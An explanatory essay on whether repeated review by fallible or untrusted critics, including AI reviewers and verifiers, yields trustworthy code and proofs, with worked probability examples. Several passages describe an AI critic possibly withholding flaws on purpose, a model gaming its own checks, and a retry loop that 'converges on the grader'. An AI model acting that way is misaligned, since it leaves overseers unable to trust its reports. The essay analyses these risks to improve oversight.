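# Does repeated find-and-fix with an untrusted critic produce work that can be trusted?

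## What does an untrusted critic give you?

In a find-and-fix loop, a critic looks for flaws in a piece of work, someone repairs what the critic reports, and the critic looks again, usually until it finds nothing more. The work, called the artifact, can be a program, a mathematical proof, a trained AI model or a written argument. The critic can be a person who tests software or reviews code, or a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on a large number of generated inputs to find failures. It can also be a red team, a group that attacks an AI model to make it misbehave so that its developers can train the misbehaviour away.

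Language models now do much of this work. In 2024 OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* introduced CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in ChatGPT's code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later OpenAI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day by October 2025. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes an AI research system in which a producer drafts proofs and code and a panel of reviewers criticises them. Early drafts nearly always had substantial faults, and almost every final result took about ten rounds.

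An untrusted critic is one whose reports may well be useful, but whose failure to find a flaw does not prove the artifact correct.

### One round of the loop

Binary search is a program of about a dozen lines that finds a number in a sorted list. It keeps two markers, `low` and `high`, at the ends of the stretch where the number could still be. It checks the entry halfway between them, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. A program has a flaw only if it fails to meet its specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do. Binary search's specification is that, given any sorted list and any number, it returns the number's position or reports that the number is absent.

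Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, told the story of a flaw in the binary search that he had written for Java's standard library. It sat in the line that computes the halfway point:

`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647. When the program searches a list of 1.5 billion entries, numbered from zero, for a number near the end, it first looks at entry 749,999,999 and moves `low` up to 750,000,000. At the next step, `low + high` comes to 2,249,999,999, which is over the limit, so the sum wraps round to a negative number. The program then tries to read an entry at a negative position and crashes.

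Sun, the company behind Java, received a report that Java's binary search had broken somebody's program. Anyone could confirm the flaw by running the search on a long enough list and watching it fail. Such a list is a witness, evidence that lets others confirm a reported flaw without trusting the critic who reported it. The fix was to calculate the midpoint as `low + (high - low) / 2`, which avoids the sum `low + high` that became too large.

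A repaired program is a new program, so it needs a new search for bugs. Bloch had also published a repair for the C language. Four days later, *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) objected that he had missed the root of the problem and that there was another problem behind it. In 2008 Bloch changed the C repair after an engineer at Nokia pointed out that the C standard did not guarantee it would work. He added that "we know that the program is correct", followed by a winking face.

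*Adversarial Review* (2026), which sets out a review procedure for AI coding agents, applies the same caution by requiring new approval for each version. The loop may end only when a reviewer approves the current version on first reading and a second critic immediately agrees. Under this rule, the work ends with a clean report, meaning a round in which the critic reports no flaw.

### A report can carry its own evidence

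The overflow bug had been in Java's library for about nine years when it broke that program. The same mistake had been in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* for two decades, although Bentley had proved his program correct and tested it. He took the faulty line to compute an average, which it does in ordinary arithmetic but not when the sum is too large for a computer's integers. Once somebody had hit the bug, anyone with a computer with enough memory could confirm it, whereas the years without a report had produced nothing that could be checked in the same way.

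A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM shows the same difference. For each faulty version, one input on which it misbehaved was enough to show that it was wrong. For a version that might be right, readers had to supply an argument instead.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers and so had 2^54 possible inputs. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that demonstrating correctness convincingly requires looking inside the mechanism and reasoning about its structure. However, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but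 not the absence* notes that testing does prove a program correct when the possible inputs are few enough to try them all.

Dijkstra also noticed that, in its whole working life, the multiplier would perform almost none of the multiplications it was capable of. People still demand that it get all of them right, because they don't know in advance which ones they will need. Someone who knew roughly which ones could ask for less. An artifact's operational profile is the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in real use. An artifact can be full of flaws and still serve well if real use almost never triggers them. A user who roughly knows the profile cares about the residual risk, which is the probability that the next test or use reveals a flaw not yet seen.

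Profiles change, though. Bloch remarks that lists of a billion entries were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. This change made the program less reliable, even though its code had stayed the same.

A clean report is some evidence that the work is sound, and its strength depends on how likely the critic was to report a flaw if there had been one. A fuzzer that never generates a list longer than a thousand entries would always pass the faulty binary search. Flaws that appear only on longer lists fall in its blind spot, the class of flaws that a given critic misses however often it looks. The fuzzer soon reaches saturation, where further search by the same critic finds almost nothing new, but the overflow is still there. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams could start to treat a clean review from their own reviewer as a guarantee of safety. They had also chosen to accept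 that it would find somewhat fewer real bugs in exchange for making fewer spurious comments.

### What a witness cures

That trade involves both errors a critic can make. A false alarm is a reported flaw that isn't real, and a miss is a real flaw that the critic doesn't report. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both for twelve AI reviewers of small hardware designs. Each of 114 specifications came with one correct and one buggy design, and reviewers saw one design at a time and could not simulate it. Eleven of the twelve models passed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but those eleven rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. A low miss rate is less impressive when the reviewer also rejects more than half of the correct designs.

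Mahmud's reviewers gave a verdict and a short reason but no witness, which here would be an input on which the design gives a wrong output. Even their correct verdicts were therefore open to doubt. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but identified the actual defect in only 41% of them. If Mahmud had required a witness, a simulator could have rejected the invented defects without anyone having to judge the model's reasoning.

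A critic that must supply witnesses can be pushed to search harder, even if it then raises more false alarms. OpenAI found with CriticGPT that a longer search produced more comprehensive critiques but also more imaginary problems. Trębacz and colleagues propose that a reviewer report a finding only when the expected benefit of a correct finding exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. A witness makes checking easier and stops most false alarms before anyone acts on them and perhaps breaks working code.

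The confirmation is only as reliable as the check that produced it. Six of Mahmud's original "buggy" designs were functionally equivalent to the correct ones and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the apparent misses before Mahmud removed them.

A witness does not help with real misses, because there is no report for it to accompany. Misses have at least three sources, which need different remedies.

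**The critic may be too weak.** In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. The model that had written the pieces reviewed them twice, each time in a fresh session, and found 42.7% of the errors in total. The study has a single author and some of its records are of doubtful provenance, but the model missed more than half the errors, which is a large gap. The natural response is to search more or use a better critic.

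**The critic may share the author's blind spots.** If it does, having the same critic search again helps little. When Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each design, 93–94% of the designs got five identical answers, and majority voting did not improve accuracy. A model reviewing its own work is the extreme case. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct errors that come from outside but leave the same errors in their own output. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average rate of 64.5% for this failure across 14 open-source models not specially trained in reasoning. In Song's later data, moving the review to a fresh conversation brought no significant gain.

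The critic can instead be a different model. In Song's experiment, one review by the author model and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with the 42.7% above. That was not significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, which was the stronger of the two, so the gain may come as much from that model's greater ability as from its being different.

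A second critic helps less if it shares the first one's blind spots. If two critics approve a faulty artifact with probabilities f₁ and f₂ and their errors are independent, both approve it with probability f₁f₂. Two critics that each pass one faulty artifact in ten would then jointly pass one in a hundred. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) gives the general probability as f₁f₂ + D, where D measures the dependence between their errors. For two small models of the same family, judging repairs to short Python programs, D was 6 percentage points, far more than the one in a hundred in the example. A critic from another family showed no clear dependence on the better of the two, but 24% of the programs it approved were wrong, compared with 4% for the better model.

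**The critic may withhold flaws on purpose.** A bug hunter can keep a security hole secret in order to sell it. With AI critics, the worry is greatest when the same model writes and reviews the code, as happens at OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks, but concede that they have no clean way to measure this. As a proxy, they compare how often authors change their code after a review comment, which is 46% of the time for model-written code and 53% for human-written code. They take this as a sign that oversight is holding up. But both rates cover only what the reviewer commented on, so they would not reveal flaws it deliberately withheld.

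Even a hostile critic can be worth using, because evidence of a flaw that you can check yourself is equally good whoever supplies it. But if the critic reports that it found no flaws, that report may be worthless.

### What it means for a loop to converge

Engineers often say that a find-and-fix loop converges. They may mean that the artifact improves each round, that the critic reports no more problems, or that the remaining risk is low enough to rely on the artifact for its intended use. People easily mistake one of these for another.

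Even steady improvement is not guaranteed. Gao and colleagues made a small model revise each of its repairs three times, whether or not a revision was needed. When the model saw up-to-date test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. The share that had been correct at some point still rose, so the model was finding good repairs and then breaking them.

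Measured improvement can also be an illusion. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, warns that a retry loop can "converge on the grader rather than on the task". In one example, a model rewrote the instructions for a second model, which rated code from 1 to 5. The aim was to bring the ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The second model then returned prose without any ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 everywhere. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted that rewrite as its best version.

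A critic can stop finding faults while the work is still wrong, and this is easiest to see when the author is its own critic. In another analysis of the same repairs, Gao and colleagues let the loop stop as soon as the model declared its work done. The model did so in 99.8% of the runs, nearly always after the first revision, and 29.5% of the programs it accepted were wrong. Requiring the program to pass visible tests as well reduced that to 2.4%. The model was small by 2026 standards, and a better one would make fewer mistakes, but with or without the tests, the loop stopped because its critic had no more complaints.

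### When even a reported flaw is hard to confirm

An input that crashes a program is about the clearest evidence of a flaw that a critic can give. Flaws in proofs are a little harder to confirm. A critic can point to the line where the argument fails, but someone competent has to read it unless a computer can check the proof. For a flaw in a research argument, the critic may have no evidence of this kind to give.

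*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) discusses arguments of this kind. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong. The paper's main example is a safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. A critic might object that two of the supporting experiments rest on the same assumption and should not count as separate evidence. That could be the most important flaw in the document, but no one can confirm it by running a test input. Within its AI safety research, Anthropic similarly distinguishes failures such as deception, for which public benchmarks exist, from problems whose solutions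 are hard to judge at all.

AI review of ordinary code becomes less reliable when the specification is vague. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a fixed ground truth, AI review is unreliable because it rejects good code as well as missing faults.

Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers can see, so the errors that remain are increasingly ones they cannot see. They treat deliberate sabotage as a separate problem, so this can happen even with an honest critic. Sciences have often recovered from such errors because experiments eventually produced evidence against them, as the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 did against the ether, the medium in which physicists had supposed that light travels. For a safety assessment, that experiment may be releasing the system. Until then, someone has to judge between a critic's objection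 and the author's reply on argument alone.

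## When does a find-and-fix loop provably end in a correct artifact?

Fuzzers and AI reviewers miss flaws, but theorists have also studied loops whose critic never misses one, so a clean report proves the artifact correct. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes such a loop between a learner and a teacher. The teacher knows a rule, such as which poker hand beats which. The learner proposes a rule, and the teacher either confirms that it is exactly right or returns a counterexample, a case the proposal gets wrong. If the learner proposes that a hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, the teacher can answer with a pair of twos, which loses to a pair of jacks.

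Angluin required a learning method to succeed whichever counterexample the teacher picks, even the least helpful one. The learner still has to trust the teacher's "yes" when it confirms that a hypothesis is correct.

Unhelpful counterexamples do slow the learner down. Suppose the learner must identify one string of ten binary digits and can propose only one string per round. A hostile teacher can answer each wrong guess with a counterexample that rules out only that guess, so the learner may need 1,023 rounds. Angluin also described a much faster strategy, in which the learner proposes a composite rule that decides each case by majority vote among the remaining candidates. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of them, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 candidates. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) showed that if the teacher picks counterexamples at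 random, the learner needs at most ten rounds on average, even without composite rules.

### A run with five proposals

Counterexample-guided synthesis writes programs in the same way. A search program proposes code, and a verifier looks for an input on which the code breaks its specification. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) works through a small example, a program that returns the larger of two integers, x and y. The specification is that the result must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The search tries expressions from short to long and sends the verifier the first one that passes on all earlier counterexamples.

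| Proposal | Counterexample (x, y) | Proposal returns | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x | none exists | | |

Each proposal is correct on all the counterexamples found before it. For instance, x + y is correct on the first three pairs but fails on (1, 1). The search went through about 200 expressions but sent only five to the verifier. The verifier is a solver that treats the specification as a logical formula instead of trying pairs one by one, so it can prove that no pair of integers breaks the fifth proposal.

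### Why the run had to succeed

The loop provably ends in a correct program because it meets three conditions, all of them necessary. First, the verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so its approval means the program is correct. Second, the search keeps every counterexample, so a rejected proposal never comes back. Third, only finitely many expressions are at most as long as the first correct one, so the search must eventually reach a correct one.

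If the critic can miss flaws, the loop still ends, but the final program may be wrong. A critic that tried only (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) would have accepted x + y. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two queries a synthesis tool can send its critic. The first is whether the critic has a counterexample, and a "no" means only that it found none. The second is whether the program is correct, and the critic must produce a counterexample if it is not. Many practical synthesis tools can use only the first.

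Jha and Seshia also studied critics that look only for counterexamples smaller than the largest correct behaviour they have seen. Engineers do something similar when they simulate a system for only as long as its longest known correct run. A learner with unlimited memory can find the right program in strictly fewer cases with such a critic than with an unrestricted one. Requiring the critic to return the smallest possible counterexample does not change what this learner can eventually find.

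The loop can repeat the same wrong candidates forever if the learner discards earlier counterexamples. For example, a search that kept only the latest counterexample would propose x, which fails on (0, 1), and switch to y. But y fails on (1, 0), which x handles correctly, so the search would return to x. Programmers guard against this by keeping old failing inputs as regression tests and rerunning them after every change.

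If the number of candidates is unlimited, the loop may never end, even with a perfect critic and a perfect memory. For example, a programmer could repair the proposal x by adding a special case for each counterexample, such as "if x is 0 and y is 1, return 1". Every repair works and no old flaw returns, but the program always fails on some other pair of integers.

In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006) ensured that the loop must end by accepting only programs with bounded inputs. Their tool, SKETCH, fills in the gaps in a partly written program. In the worst case, each of the 2^m possible inputs of m bits turns up once as a counterexample, after which no input is left on which the program could fail. Real runs were far shorter. SKETCH needed 21 rounds for a program that counts the ones in a 16-bit word, which has 65,536 possible inputs.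 Across the test problems, the number of rounds rose roughly in line with the number of unknown bits in the gaps.

A loop can handle infinitely many candidates if every round makes measurable progress. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns which strings a finite-state machine accepts. Such a machine reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. There are infinitely many of these machines, but each counterexample forces the learner's next proposal to have more states than the last, and a proposal never has more states than the smallest correct machine, so the loop must stop. The teacher must also answer whether particular strings belong to the set being learned.

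All of this assumes the critic raises no false alarms. A false counterexample to the fifth proposal would have made the search discard a correct program and continue.

### Replacing the perfect critic with random tests

Angluin recognised that a human expert can hardly be expected to confirm that a whole rule is exactly right, but can often judge single cases. She therefore replaced the perfect teacher with random tests. In each round, the learner draws random cases and checks the current proposal on them. A case that the proposal gets wrong serves as the counterexample. If the proposal passes enough cases in a row, the learner accepts it.

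The price is that the result is no longer certain or exact. An artifact's error is the probability that it fails on a case drawn at random from a given distribution. The user chooses a tolerable error, ε, and a tolerable probability, δ, that the loop accepts something worse. In round i, the learner accepts after

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

passing tests, rounded up. The accepted artifact then has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning theorists call such a result probably approximately correct, and they still use Angluin's count, for example in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025).

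Suppose the current version has an error rate greater than ε. Each fresh test then exposes an error with probability greater than ε, so the version passes q independent tests with probability less than (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq).

That would be enough for a single version, but the loop could accept a bad version in any round. Angluin therefore divided the total risk δ among the rounds, allowing round i a risk of δ/2^i. These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the loop runs. In round i, q must then be large enough that e^(−εq) is at most δ/2^i. Taking logarithms gives εq ≥ ln(1/δ) + i ln 2, and dividing by ε gives the formula.

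Take ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which means accepting at most one failure in a hundred uses, with 95% confidence. In round 10, the formula gives 100 × (2.996 + 6.931) = 992.7, so the tenth version must pass 993 tests in a row. The first version needs 369, and each later round adds about 69. Ten rounds need at most 6,813 tests in total, and usually fewer, because a round ends at its first failure. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) adds up the tests in the same way and finds that the total grows with the square of the number of rounds.

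The bound holds even if whoever makes the repairs is careless or hostile, because each version is tested from scratch. But it doesn't guarantee that the loop will end, since a bad enough repairer might never produce a version that passes.

The tests must be fresh, meaning that the learner draws them after the version is final. A programmer who has already seen the 993 cases could write a special case for each one and pass them all, however the program behaves on other inputs. For this reason, old failing inputs don't count towards the 993, though they are useful for stopping a flaw from coming back.

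The tests must also come from real use, because the guarantee only limits error on the distribution the tests are drawn from. If a fuzzer generates the tests, the guarantee covers only the fuzzer's inputs. Even with the right distribution, a 1% guarantee leaves room for rare flaws. For example, Java's faulty binary search would have easily passed such tests in its early years.

Finally, someone or something must judge each result correctly. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, a program that fails on 2% of inputs appears to fail on only 1%, so the 993 passes support a bound of 2% instead of 1%. If the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

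### A proof instead of silence

The loop can also end without relying on anyone's failure to find a flaw, if the producer supplies a formal proof that the artifact meets its specification and a proof checker accepts it. The checker rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the earlier ones. It doesn't need to be good at finding flaws, and like a witness to a flaw, the proof can be checked without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it.

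*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a find-and-fix loop that ends with a formal check. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-5 writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and another looks for errors. If the second instance rejects the proof, it reports where the argument fails and gives its evidence to the first. Once it accepts the proof, the first instance translates it into the language of Lean, a proof checker. A human then confirms that the premises and conclusion in Lean match the original theorem's, and Lean checks the steps in between, so the critic's approval determines only when to attempt a formal proof.

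The loop produced arguments for five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and for almost a third of 66 published conjectures in number theory. But when Le Duc and Liberti posted the paper in November 2025, translating and checking the proofs was taking much longer than they had expected, and they told readers not to treat any of them as correct yet. They also point out that the Lean check verifies only the formal proof, so the ordinary-language version could still contain an error that the translation removed.

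The human step is there because Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Similarly, if a specification for the larger of two integers, x and y, didn't require the result to equal x or y, a program that always returned one more than the larger integer would provably satisfy it.

Failing to find a proof, on the other hand, is weak evidence that the work is wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked language models to write specifications for 164 short programming problems. A specification counted as good if a model could prove that it allowed all the known correct results and could not prove that it allowed any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the problems. But when given specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, it could complete the proofs for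 the correct results for only 30% of them. Much of the failure may therefore have come from the proving, so the 28% is a poor measure of how well models write specifications.

### What testing found in verified software

Researchers have tested software that came with machine-checked proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe three years of testing compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined.

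Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. One of them was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning, but its errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. The Csmith team, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reported that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler, where much of the optimisation takes place. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could no longer find any wrong-code errors in its development version. This clean report is stronger evidence than most, because the same critic had found such errors in every other compiler.

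Yang and colleagues still saw a need to test verified compilers. Such a compiler's proof relies on formal descriptions of C and of the machine's instructions, which are complicated and can be wrong. The proof also usually leaves out components such as the libraries and the parser, which reads the source code.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined these gaps more closely in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that coordinate the machines, although they spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs evidently helped.

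Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system. Verdi's developers assumed that one network read would return a client's whole request, so the server could crash when only part had arrived. Chapar was proved correct assuming a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could stop clients from seeing later updates.

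Two more bugs were in the specifications. IronFleet's, for example, did not require the system to carry out a request only once if the network duplicated it. The remaining three were in the verification tools, and two of these could let incorrect programs pass verification.

The study covered only three research prototypes, and it concentrated on their own code and specifications, so it may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Even so, it suggests that once a proof exists, a find-and-fix loop should focus on the kinds of components where these bugs were found. The faulty components typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs assumed was correct. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests these components rather than the verified code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after studying those bugs, so it may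 do less well on new ones.

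## What do repeated clean reports show?

Find-and-fix loops often end with someone running the same critic several times on the latest version and accepting that version if every report is clean. Few end with a formal proof or hundreds of fresh random tests. The strength of the evidence from clean reports depends on how often the critic misses a flaw and whether it would miss the same flaw again.

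### From clean reports to a probability

Suppose a critic repeatedly reviews 1,000 artifacts, 500 of them flawed. It never raises a false alarm, so the 500 sound artifacts always get clean reports, but each review of a flawed artifact has an independent 50% chance of missing the flaw. About 250 flawed artifacts will still have only clean reports after one review, 125 after two and 16 after five. About 516 artifacts will then have five clean reports, 16 of them flawed, so such an artifact has about a 3% chance of being flawed.

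In general, let q be the probability of a flaw before any report, called the prior, and m the chance of a miss. An artifact is flawed and still gets n clean reports with probability q·mⁿ. It is sound with probability 1 − q, and then all n reports are clean anyway. The probability that an artifact with n clean reports is flawed is the first of these as a share of the two together:

q·mⁿ / (q·mⁿ + 1 − q)

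With q = 0.5, m = 0.5 and n = 5, this is 0.0156 / 0.5156, or 3%.

The term mⁿ is correct only if each report is an independent chance to catch the flaw. Suppose instead that 50 of the 500 flawed artifacts have only flaws in the critic's blind spot. After five clean reports, about 14 of the other 450 remain, plus all 50, so 64 of the 564 remaining artifacts are flawed, or 11%. More reports can remove only the 14, so the probability that a remaining artifact is flawed never falls below 50 in 550, or 9%.

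A milder version of this is probably more common, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose the critic has a 10% chance of missing the flaw in half of the flawed artifacts and a 90% chance in the other half. Its average miss rate is still 50%, so a single clean report is as strong evidence as before, but after five clean reports there is a 23% chance of a flaw.

| Clean reports | Every flawed artifact missed 50% of the time | One flawed artifact in ten in the blind spot | Half missed 10% of the time, half 90% |
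|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9% | 6% |

For a critic that withholds every flaw, m is 1 and the formula gives q, however many clean reports there are. Users rarely know that a critic is hostile, but even suspicion limits what clean reports can show. A 10% chance that the critic is withholding every flaw gives the same 9% floor as the blind spot in the table.

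The share of drafts that are flawed matters as much as the miss rate, and on a hard problem nearly every draft is flawed. If 99 drafts in 100 are flawed and a system keeps trying new ones until one gets five clean reports, the accepted draft has a 76% chance of being flawed, even if the miss rate m is 0.5 and every miss is independent. Repair also leaves behind the flaws that the critic cannot detect, so a miss rate measured on first drafts will usually be too low for the final version.

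### When repeated checks really do add up

According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), someone can safely add up passed checks only if each check has a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. That limit must hold whatever the party defending the claim does and whatever happened in earlier rounds.

Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication meets this condition. Someone claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The tester picks a column r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If the claim is false, AB − C has a nonzero entry somewhere. Changing the digit of r that multiplies this entry changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so at most one of the digit's two values can make them equal. A false claim therefore passes the check at most half the time. With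 new random digits each round, the probability that it passes five rounds is at most 1 in 32, whatever the error.

The checks here are independent because the tester uses random digits. Asking a language model twice also involves random sampling, but the second answer may miss the same errors as the first. Zhang and colleagues would accept a model as the checker only if someone could limit its chance of passing a false claim against every possible strategy. They also point out that each additional check is another chance to reject a true claim.

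### Five passes on olympiad proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied repeated checking to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model writes a solution and tries to improve it. The same model, prompted as a verifier, then checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification. In an optional step, the model rereads the report and deletes objections it judges mistaken. The model then revises the solution, and the verifier checks it again. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes verification five times out of five.

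Huang and Yang report that the pipeline solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and they published the full proofs. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had scored the same models between 21% and 38% when each submitted the best of its 32 attempts. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

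These results are good evidence that the whole procedure improves proofs, but weaker evidence that a proof is correct once it has passed five times, because Huang and Yang did not measure how often their verifier misses an error. Their impression was that it seldom misses critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it missed. That is true of errors the model overlooks by chance. A flaw it misses half the time gets through five independent passes once in 32. A flaw it misses 90% of the time gets through 59% of the time, and a false claim that every run accepts always gets through. This last case is a real possibility because the same model writes the proof, checks it and reviews the objections.

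### Stricter rules and outside graders

Several later systems still rejected a proof on a single objection. Majority voting works badly when each reviewer misses most errors. If five independent reviewers each miss a flaw 70% of the time, a majority misses it 84% of the time, but all five miss it only 17% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern on 300 graded olympiad solutions. Rejecting on any objection worked better with more reviews, while majority voting hardly changed.

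They then built a loop similar to Huang and Yang's around Gemini 3 Pro Preview and graded its final proofs for the 2025 olympiad by hand. The model alone earned 13 of 42 points. With twelve parallel reviews of the whole proof, it earned 17, and none of the six proofs got full marks, so twelve reviews did not make a proof safe to accept. A version that reviewed the whole proof first and then smaller and smaller parts of it earned 22. The prompts, models and graders all differed from Huang and Yang's, so the gap between the two results can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

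A stricter system did better in 2026. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's official entry to that year's olympiad, which used three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the general release, one fine-tuned on examples of proofs and reviews, and one further trained by reinforcement learning. All three wrote drafts, 384 per problem in the first round. The two specially trained versions each judged every draft eight times, and the system accepted a draft only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. Otherwise it revised the best drafts and tried again.

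The system accepted proofs for four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. For the other two, it accepted nothing before the deadline and submitted its highest-ranked drafts, which earned one point out of seven each. The total of 30 points was enough for a gold medal. The system's own judges and a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had both estimated the total at about 32. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the two failed proofs and call it a shared blind spot.

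A wrong proof can still pass such a rule. Of the 25 proofs accepted on their 30 practice problems, the outside jury gave 23 full marks and took one point off another for a formality. It gave the last one zero because an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. Yet each of the three versions had given this proof full marks eight times out of eight, for a total of 24 clean reports.

More judgments from the same version did not remove the problem either. In separate runs, one version did all the work and accepted a proof only after at least 60 valid judgments, all giving full marks. The general release accepted proofs for 23 problems, but the jury's scores for them totaled 16 points below the maximum, so at least three were not fully correct. A flaw that this version missed 80% of the time would survive 60 independent judgments less than twice in a million, so the flaws that got through must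 have been ones it almost never detected. Under the same rule, the version fine-tuned on examples accepted 21 proofs, and the jury gave them all full marks. The jury also consists of models, so it may have missed errors too.

Two other systems had clean records in small samples. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a proof-writing system on 18 research projects proposed by mathematicians. With GPT-5.5 as both author and verifier, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the mathematicians upheld all 17. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level problems in theoretical computer science, has three separately sampled runs of GPT-5.5 vote on each proof. One of its authors checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. At 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted proofs could still be up to 16% for the first system and up to 26% for the second.

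*Magenta* (2026) gave the untrusted critic a narrower job. For the 2026 olympiad, its system counted a solution as complete only if the proof checker Lean accepted a formal version and a model then found that this version covered the whole informal argument.

### How often AI verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, bring together 58 studies of the verifiers that developers use to reward models in training. They conclude that model-based verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. One exception, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in another test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Simple programs that compare an answer with a key also tend to err by rejecting correct answers, usually because they are in an unexpected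 format.

If the critic can raise false alarms, the 1 − q in the formula becomes (1 − q)(1 − a)ⁿ, where a is the chance that the critic objects to a sound artifact. If the MATH-500 verifier's errors were independent, requiring five clean reports would let through only 0.4% of wrong answers but reject 59% of correct ones. If half the answers were wrong to begin with, about 1% of those that passed would be wrong.

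Like independence, a fixed miss rate is a doubtful assumption, because the rate depends on who wrote the work. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier caught 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because stronger models make more plausible mistakes. At a miss rate of 83%, five independent clean reports would lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 28%.

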